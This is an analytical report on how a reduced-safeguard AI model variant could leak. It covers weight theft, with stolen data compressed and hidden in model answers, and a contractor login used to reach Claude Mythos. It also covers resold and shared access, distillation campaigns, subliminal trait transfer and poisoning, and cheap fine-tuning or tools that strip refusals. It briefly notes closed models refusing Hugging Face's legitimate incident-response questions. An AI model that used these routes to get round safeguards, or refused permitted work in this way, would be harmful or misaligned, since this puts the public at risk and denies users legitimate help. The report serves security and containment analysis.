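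In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how far a thief could compress a model's weights. Companies that compress models to run them cheaply can reach about fourfold with little loss, but they need the smaller model to work straight away. A thief can compress further because the damage can be repaired later with some retraining. The researchers tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. They cut the storage for each weight from 16 bits to an average of 1.15, then retrained the model on about 0.01% as much data as its developers had used. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 56.5% for the original. The researchers call this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about fourteen.

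Compression worked less well on a larger model. The score of Qwen2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at about fivefold compression and to 48.5% at about tenfold. The researchers retrained it much less than the small model, so a thief who retrained it for longer might do better. The paper's suggestion that 100-fold compression might be possible has weaker support. The compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight Llama model stayed numerically close to the originals at even higher ratios, but the researchers lacked the resources to test fully how well the model still worked.

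Brown and colleagues then used a version of the formula to estimate how long it would take to steal a model's weights from a public AI service. Their imaginary model has 1.8 trillion weights and takes up 3.6 terabytes. The thief has already broken into the server and can read the weights but cannot plug in a drive, so hides the data in the model's answers to fake accounts. The researchers allow for up to 200,000 fake accounts among 100 million daily users, and assume that up to a tenth of what each account receives is stolen data. The table shows the times at these upper limits, for both the 16-fold compression the researchers report and the 32-fold compression they assume in their estimates.

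| What each account receives per day | No compression | Sixteenfold | 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 375 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 7 days | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | 9 hours | 4 hours |

The researchers also assume a 0.1% chance each day that the defender notices. In the text-only case, the thief then has about a 0.2% chance of finishing without compression and a 69% chance with sixteenfold compression. These odds depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. If it were 1% a day, the 69% would fall to about 2%. The researchers acknowledge that their model also leaves out the possibility that a busier thief is easier to catch.

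A variant for one customer would be much harder to steal by this route. Suppose its deployment has 1,000 users who receive only text, at the same rate of ten pages a day. Even if the thief controlled every account, taking the 3.6-terabyte model at sixteenfold compression would require about 200 years. AI agents can write far more than ten pages a day, so the theft could take much less time, but a small deployment still has little traffic in which to hide it. The thief would do better to look for a faster connection, such as a backup or maintenance link, or to recruit somebody who can carry out a drive.

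### Leaks and thefts on record

The best-known leaks started with people who had received the weights legitimately. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights publicly. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. RAND mentions both leaks and counts one, arguably two, cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

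The Mistral leak is the closest precedent for a variant getting out through a customer, since it took only one employee with access to the file. A cleared official who leaked a military variant would risk prison, which should deter most people but would not deter an engineer who made an extra copy without thinking of it as a leak.

There is less evidence about break-ins. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, though they mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. Somebody who published a leading closed model, or sold it widely, would attract attention, so it is fairly safe to conclude that nobody has done so. But an intelligence service would use the model quietly. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts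 it spoke to said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If the stolen model were a classified variant, the government would probably classify the theft as well. The record is also short, since the Pentagon has used Claude Gov only since March 2025.

Two incidents became public in October 2026, and as far as anyone has reported, neither exposed any weights. In the first, Cathedral, a startup that does cyber work for the US military and government, broke into Anthropic's business systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers had tried for a few days and failed. Its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in another company's business software, and reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic said the agents had accessed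 a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no source code or weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off the access the same day. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa adds that Anthropic found no evidence of anyone else using the same flaws.

The two companies disagree about how serious the incident was. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. The incident suggests that RAND's feasibility scores are out of date, because the experts gave them in 2024, before AI agents could do this kind of work. A small team can now attempt attacks that used to require a larger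 one. The incident does not show that an intruder could have reached the weights from the personnel files, since a well-run laboratory keeps the weights on separate systems.

The other incident involved an alleged insider. On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. TechSpot reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, but a recording of executives could reveal who has access to the weights and how the company protects them.

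## How could the variant spread through its users and its outputs?

People outside the deployment can use a variant with a working login, even if its weights stay on one server. They can also save its answers and train another model on them. Anthropic ran into the problem of outside use on the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model it had held back from the public.

### The Mythos case of April 2026

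On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. The forum was a Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web, the group also showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

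One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used this person's credentials, together with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI startup. Landymore's *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Dangerous New Mythos AI* says the leak revealed some details of how Anthropic had stored earlier models online, and the group used these to guess where Mythos would be. Bloomberg's source also claimed to have permission to use Anthropic's technology for evaluating models, through a company that did contract work for Anthropic, in which case nobody had to break a password.

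The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use the model. The other details, including the date of the first access and the claim that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, depend mostly on the source's account. The source said the group had kept to harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, because it only wanted to play with new models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says instead that the group wanted to avoid Anthropic's notice.

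Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its own core systems. Landymore writes that Anthropic had found no evidence of any unauthorised access to Mythos, but the other outlets report the narrower statement, which is probably correct. Anthropic made that statement in the first days of the investigation, and seems to have been responding to Bloomberg's reporting rather than to an alarm of its own.

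Nobody has reported that any weights were moved. The weak point was probably the permissions in the contractor's environment. If Anthropic's servers had checked whether each user was allowed to use each model, correctly guessing the location of Mythos should not have given anyone access to it. The same weakness would be more serious with a helpful-only model, which outside evaluators may also reach through a contractor's systems. If the source was right about the other unreleased models, one contractor's login gave access to several of them.

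A China-linked group may also have accessed Mythos, though this is unconfirmed. Citing one unnamed person, Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that the US government restricted Mythos and Fable 5 in June partly because it suspected this. Albergotti could not establish which organisation it was or how it had got in. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly attributed the order to the way around Fable 5's safeguards.

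### The trade in resold access

People also sell access. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so resellers there use what developers call "transfer stations", servers abroad that forward customers' requests to Claude through accounts the reseller controls and send back the answers. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* found that customers mostly pay about 10% of the official price. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to an occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants in one ordinary Beijing office building were in this business.

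The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a similar service that researchers at Okta, an identity security company, found through advertisements on criminal forums and messaging platforms. Poison Claude pools accounts that come with free credit from cloud companies. A configuration error briefly revealed that it had 881 users. The service listed several Opus and Sonnet models, all ordinary commercial versions of Claude, but not Mythos.

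Access to a vetted programme is harder to resell than access to a public service, because the developer knows each customer and there are far fewer accounts to pool. But some resellers have adapted to customer checks by setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, which sign business agreements with Anthropic or Amazon, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*. A developer that vets companies for a reduced-safeguard variant has to recognise these shell companies and also ask who each customer's contractors are, since the April group came in through a contractor.

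The reseller sees everything that passes through its server, because it has to read each request to forward it. An engineer who used a resold account for confidential work would give the reseller both the questions and the answers. Some Chinese developers say that resellers keep these logs and sell them as training data, but International Business Times UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* notes that nobody has confirmed this on a large scale.

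### What access controls miss when an insider shares

The operator of a variant can give each person a named account, so that it can vet people individually and close one account without cutting off the rest. But the account identifies whoever logged in, who may not be the person asking the question. An analyst with access can put a colleague's question to the variant and email back the answer. An analyst might also build an office tool that sends everyone's requests through their own account, and may not think of this as sharing access. Where staff build their own AI tools, this is probably more common than passing on questions by hand, and it can add dozens of users at once.

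Hardware keys make logins harder to steal. Each key is a small device that answers a fresh challenge at each login, using a secret that never leaves the device, so a thief who has only the password cannot get in. The key offers no protection after login, so the owner can still hand over the keyboard or leave a program running that passes on other people's requests. Lending the key is at least inconvenient, because the owner cannot log in while someone else has it.

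The operator can also accept requests only from machines on one network. This would stop someone from using a borrowed password at home. It would not have stopped the April group if, as seems likely, Anthropic's systems accepted connections from the contractor's environment. A network with no outside connections is a much stronger barrier, but it does not stop people who already work on it. The likely unauthorised user of a classified variant is a colleague who has the required clearance but whose job does not entitle them to use it.

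Usage logs can reveal account sharing after it has happened. The best published list of warning signs is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which advises AI companies to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a whole business. These signs fit a reseller with hundreds of customers, but not small-scale sharing. If a colleague asks ten questions a week through someone's account, the owner just seems to be having a busy week, and a stranger who uses it to build websites looks like a tester.

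Investigators also need logs to work from. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This suits companies with secrets to protect, but if the automated monitor misses a shared account, investigators have no stored conversations to review.

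With all four controls in place, an outsider would find it hard to get in without help. An insider could still share access, though the records would usually show whose account was used. That should deter people who know they are breaking a rule, but it will do less to deter those who think they are just helping a colleague.

### Copying a model's abilities from its answers

Anyone who can use a variant can save its answers and train a second model, called the student, to answer in a similar way. This is called distillation, and it can give the student some of the ability behind those answers without access to the variant's weights. Written-out reasoning is especially useful for this because it includes the steps as well as the result. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

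They also accuse competitors of doing it to them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for the four in the table.

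| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

Anthropic had earlier put Alibaba's campaign at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Either the campaign grew very quickly or Anthropic had at first seen only part of it. Anthropic also says Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its own users' requests to Claude in ten days and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. Requests from real users are presumably harder to recognise than those from a script working through a list of questions.

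OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Moonshot, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The NSA, CISA and FBI list six Chinese companies and state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

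China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. The accusers have their own interests, since the American companies compete with the Chinese ones, which the US government wants to slow down. Still, two companies that compete with each other have described much the same conduct, so large-scale copying probably took place. The exact counts are less reliable, because they depend on how each company decided which accounts belonged to whom. The effect of the copying is also unclear. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says that nobody outside knows how much of Kimi K3's advanced ability came from distillation and how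 much from its developers' own work.

Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. It also said it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. People who spoke to The Information said the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. When one developer makes distillation harder, distillers may just move to another.

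Zhipu's case is the most relevant to reduced-safeguard variants. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences too hard to get past, and moved on to the older Opus 4.6. A customer account for Mythos 5, where those defences are lifted, would have given Zhipu access to the abilities it had given up on copying. Anthropic would have had to detect the copying from patterns of use, because no classifier would have blocked the answers.

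Someone distilling the variant, by training another model on its answers, may not need millions of them. About 1,000 examples were enough in Bengio and colleagues' cases, and one person could collect that many from a small deployment within days, whereas smuggling the weights out in the variant's text answers could take centuries. This comparison somewhat overstates what distillation can do, because a thousand examples mostly bring out abilities that the student model already has in some form. They can't transfer everything a leading model knows, though someone who wants help with one kind of attack doesn't need all of that knowledge.

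The student is also unlikely to inherit the safeguards, because whoever trains it decides which refusals, if any, to include in the training data. Anthropic has warned that distilled models may lack its safeguards and could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Harmless answers can help too

Keeping the variant's answers secret would not close this route completely, because answers from an ordinary, safeguarded model can also help elicit harmful capabilities in other models. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked leading models only harmless questions on subjects close to a dangerous one, then fine-tuned open-weight models on the answers. No single question or answer was dangerous, so there was nothing for the safeguards to block.

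When the researchers tested the result on hazardous chemistry, the training had closed about 40% of the gap between the original open-weight model and a leading model that had no restrictions. The training worked better when the leading model was stronger and when there were more answers to train on. The test covered one field and judged written answers, so it is weaker evidence of whether anyone could do the work in a laboratory.

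The finding means that a developer can't stop all harmful distillation by restricting access to its variants, because the public model is enough for part of it. But 60% of the gap remained, and an unrestricted variant that answers dangerous questions directly would probably help a distiller close more of it, so the variant's answers are still worth guarding. The public model will become a more important source for distillers as it improves.

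### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases the student learns from the content of the answers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can also pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to the trait.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls. They had this copy, the teacher, continue lists of numbers, and threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, though the training data contained only numbers. Training on numbers from a teacher with no special love of owls did not have this effect.

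The same thing happened with misalignment, a more worrying trait. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They collected number lists from it and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students trained on numbers from harmless teachers did so less than 1% of the time. Traits also passed through computer code and written-out reasoning about math problems, which are closer to what companies train on.

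The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the trait to Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Traits did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which started from the same initial weights.

Some simple mathematics helps to explain this. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let J be a table of how much each output moves when each weight moves. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. If the student starts from the same base and takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

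Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, not away from it. This holds whatever the questions are about. If the student has a different base, its table J is different and the argument fails. The result covers only one small step with exact outputs, while real training takes thousands of steps on sampled text. It therefore makes the experiments less surprising but does not guarantee that any particular trait will pass to the student.

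The experiments were artificial, since nobody trains a commercial model on lists of numbers generated by a model that likes owls, and some traits did not transfer. Later work suggests that the accidental effect is fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it and traced it to a small number of places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have chosen a different next word or number. Leaving these out of the training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

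Someone who wants a trait to spread between models can apparently make the transfer more robust. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) turned this kind of transfer into a deliberate attack that worked between different models, even after another model had reworded every example in the training data.

None of these experiments used a military or security variant, and a weaker tendency to refuse may not pass to another model as easily as a preference for owls. The developer still has more reason to worry than a foreign competitor, because its public models often share a base model with its variants, while a competitor's student model usually does not. The concern applies to variants with changed weights, such as helpful-only models and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Mythos 5.1 shares its weights with Fable, the public model, so it has no separate trait to pass on, although its answers may still contain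 content that Fable's would not.

A developer that reuses a variant's answers should therefore not rely on deleting the dangerous ones. It would be safer to label everything the variant writes and keep it out of the training data for any model with the same base. This is hard because a variant used for ordinary work leaves code in shared repositories and reports in shared folders, and people who later collect training data there may not know which model wrote them. The Pentagon's plan to let companies train models on classified data raises the same problem. If Claude Gov had helped write some of those documents, a new Claude model could learn from them.

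## Could someone rebuild the variant from another copy of the model?

Someone who never gets near the deployment can still build much the same variant if they have a copy of the ordinary model. To make a variant with changed weights, developers usually train an existing model a little further, so that

variant's weights = base model's weights + a small change

Nearly all the cost of making the variant goes into the base model. A thief who has the base model can train their own small change to it. The thief's weights will not match the developer's, but this hardly matters if the resulting model answers the same requests.

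The rebuilt model would lack anything else the developer had trained into the variant. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber both to refuse less and to analyse compiled software, and removing the refusals from GPT-5.4 would not reproduce that skill. GPT-5.5-Cyber would be easier to imitate, because OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive.

### What it costs to remove refusals

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research from 2024 in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to undermine its safety training. The researchers did not have the model's weights, so they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers. They also undermined the safety training of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. A developer that sells fine-tuning may therefore unintentionally let a customer create a reduced-safeguard variant, although that variant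 stays on the developer's machines, where the developer can delete it.

Stronger models did no better a year later. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's R1 and the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then allowed customers to fine-tune. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on a scale of how harmful their answers were. Afterwards, they refused very few, and all scored over 80%. The researchers noted that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attacks on the three closed models. However, someone running stolen weights would have no reason to install one.

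By 2026 people could rebuild such a variant without any expertise. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes a test by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety company. Using a free tool and no specialist hardware, the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes.

Weakening a very large model's refusals costs more, but still little for a company or a criminal group. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of Zhipu's latest open-weight model. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, Anthropic spent about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, on weakening the model's refusals. That work would take 64 GPUs, the kind of chip that runs these models, a day and a half. On three standard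 tests, the altered model refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of harmful requests. It did as well as the original on science, and its scores on some hacking tests fell by only a few percent.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has a motive to make GLM-5.3 look unsafe. But the weights are public, and anyone can check the result for a few thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model.

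Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the weights of the latest Claude or GPT models, whose refusals may be harder to remove. Murphy's results are a reason not to count on that, since the closed models of 2025 lost their refusals as completely as the open one did. Developers are working on models that resist this kind of change, but Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that a few dozen examples and a few minutes could still defeat the safeguards.

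### A change that fits in 200 megabytes

If the developer stores the change separately, as an adapter, the file can be very small. Suppose the adapter contains 100 million changed numbers and each takes up 2 bytes:

100 million × 2 bytes = 200 megabytes = 1.6 billion bits

1.6 billion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

A terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to send over the same 1-megabit link. A speed limit that makes stealing the whole model over the network impractical therefore gives the adapter almost no protection.

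The adapter is useless without the base model, because it is a list of corrections to that model's weights. A thief who has the base model could make a similar adapter for a few thousand dollars. Stealing the developer's adapter would save little more than that, unless the developer also trained it in a rare skill or on secret documents.

The ordinary model's weights therefore need the same protection as the variant's. If a developer keeps the ordinary model on less secure servers, someone could steal it and easily rebuild the variant. The ordinary model is also likely to be the easier target, because a public service needs more machines than a single deployment and may run in several companies' data centres. Claude Gov probably shares a base with a commercial Claude model, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. If it does, perfect security on the classified network would not stop someone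 from stealing the commercial model and removing its refusals.

Murphy and colleagues recommend that developers treat every model that people can fine-tune as the most dangerous version of itself. Their advice was meant for released models, but it applies equally to stored weights, since anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune them.

### Larger models have more to hide

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on FAR.AI's safety-gap experiments, reports tests of ten models from two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models ranged from 500 million to 405 billion weights.

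The researchers measured each model's knowledge and willingness separately. To test knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. Models rarely refuse these questions because they are harmless in themselves. The researchers took the option the model rated most probable, so they got an answer even where the model would have refused. To test willingness, they asked 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons and had another model judge whether each answer complied. They then modified the models to stop them refusing, either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by altering the weights without any training, and repeated the measurements. A single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips could handle models of up to about 300 billion weights.

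Removing the refusals left the models' knowledge almost unchanged. In the Llama family, the smallest model answered about 55% of the knowledge questions correctly and the largest about 85%, where guessing would score 25%. Willingness changed enormously. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. At that top rate, effective dangerous capability, which is accuracy multiplied by compliance, comes to:

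smallest model: 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52

largest model: 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

With safeguards in place, most of the models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. Someone who tested only these versions would have concluded that the largest model was no more dangerous than the smallest. A developer deciding how well to guard a model's weights should therefore look at what the model does without refusals.

A thief could remove the safeguards without making the model much worse, because the method without training had almost no effect on quality. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by less in the larger models.

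The researchers also included sets of harmless training examples, because earlier work had found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. A customer that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork might create a reduced-safeguard variant without noticing, and would have no reason to contain it.

The researchers say that these scores may overstate the danger, because a model may answer dangerous questions less accurately than the harmless ones in the test. They also tested only two model families, neither of which had special protection against such changes. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3, a much more capable model, suggests that the main finding still holds, since GLM-5.3 also lost its refusals and kept most of its ability.

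### What people can already download

A leaked variant would add little if people could already download an equally capable model that refused just as little. They can certainly download models that refuse little. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models stripped of refusals by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports a broader count of more than 29,000 repositories there in late September for models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. Many of these are probably copies or compressed versions of the same few models.

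The developer of one free tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times, according to The Irish Times. These are the developer's own figures, and the downloads could come from far fewer than 13 million people, some of whom may not have used the models.

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 overall. Three in five models failed, including every one that had been stripped of its refusals. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 97 as released and about 3 after being stripped. Stripped versions of popular models usually appeared online within three days of release, and the researchers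 ran one of them, based on an Alibaba model, on a laptop.

The test measured whether a model provides what someone asks for, not whether that person could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists were using such models. Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face, objected that a stripped model is not necessarily harmful, because refusals also block useful work. When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in on its servers, the leading closed models treated its questions as an attack and refused them, so the company used Chinese open-weight models.

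Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

So the value of a leaked variant depends on how much more the underlying model can do than the best publicly downloadable model, not on the variant's lack of refusals.

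### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure this lead by counting the months between the release of the best open-weight model and the earlier release of the first closed model that did equally well.

Two government bodies have evaluated GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also covers general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates from its own indexes.

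Other estimates cover general ability. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report that compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises an analysis by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who applied one fixed index to models released since May 2024. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, eight of which have non-public questions.

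| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| HeadTopics, on Raschka | General ability on release | Mostly 2 to 6 months |
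| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The smallest estimates probably understate how far open models lag behind. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, which may explain why the gap is wider on private tests. Raschka's shortest recent gap was 64 days, for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the gap is narrowest on the day a model is released. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Another reason for caution is that Mozilla campaigns for open models. For hacking, the ability that most worries the developers of these variants, roughly four to seven months seems a fair estimate. The lead is longer for a variant of a model that the laboratory has not released, because these comparisons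 mostly count from public releases.

AISI measured the gap on hacking at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which outsiders gained access to in April 2026, could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and about five months later the open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to matching it. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a full working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder set of tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. If someone had leaked Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have had this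 ability about five months sooner.

Few people can run the best open-weight models at home. Kimi K3's files are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses 64 or more AI chips. On one general index, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below it. The models that people strip of safeguards and run on laptops are therefore much further behind than the table suggests. A leaked copy of a leading variant would be just as hard to run, so in its first months it would mainly help states, companies and well-funded criminals.

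### Whether a few months are worth the trouble

Some people conclude that containment achieves little, because even a perfectly guarded variant will have a free equivalent within the year, and someone will strip that model's refusals within days. Gomes adds that restrictions can backfire, because people who cannot get a capable model through a supervised channel will use one that nobody monitors. The authorities then see less, and the risk may not fall by much. The developer of the removal tool objects on political grounds that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful.

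Gomes's argument is about limits on open-weight releases, and it is weaker when applied to a secret variant. A vetted security team that uses Mythos 5 under Anthropic's monitoring already has the sort of supervised channel Gomes wants, and keeping the weights in one place does not push the team to use something else.

For the most capable models, a delay of months can be valuable. AISI calls this gap "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic's partners used the period after April to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A leak at the start of that period would have given attackers the same tool at the same time.

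Five months may not be enough, because after a flaw is found, developers still have to write a fix and users have to install it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week. Fixes can also help attackers while users wait for them. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. If defenders are this slow, shortening their head start is harmful.

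A month's lead also means more when models improve quickly. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a smaller gap than its predecessors had, but added that "the months are denser now". According to Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a model that trails by 4.4 months can manage tasks only a little over half as long.

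This case for buying time is strongest in software, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. Biology has no equivalent of a security update that reaches everyone in a few weeks. Delay still postpones the danger in biology, but it helps less unless governments and laboratories use the time to prepare.

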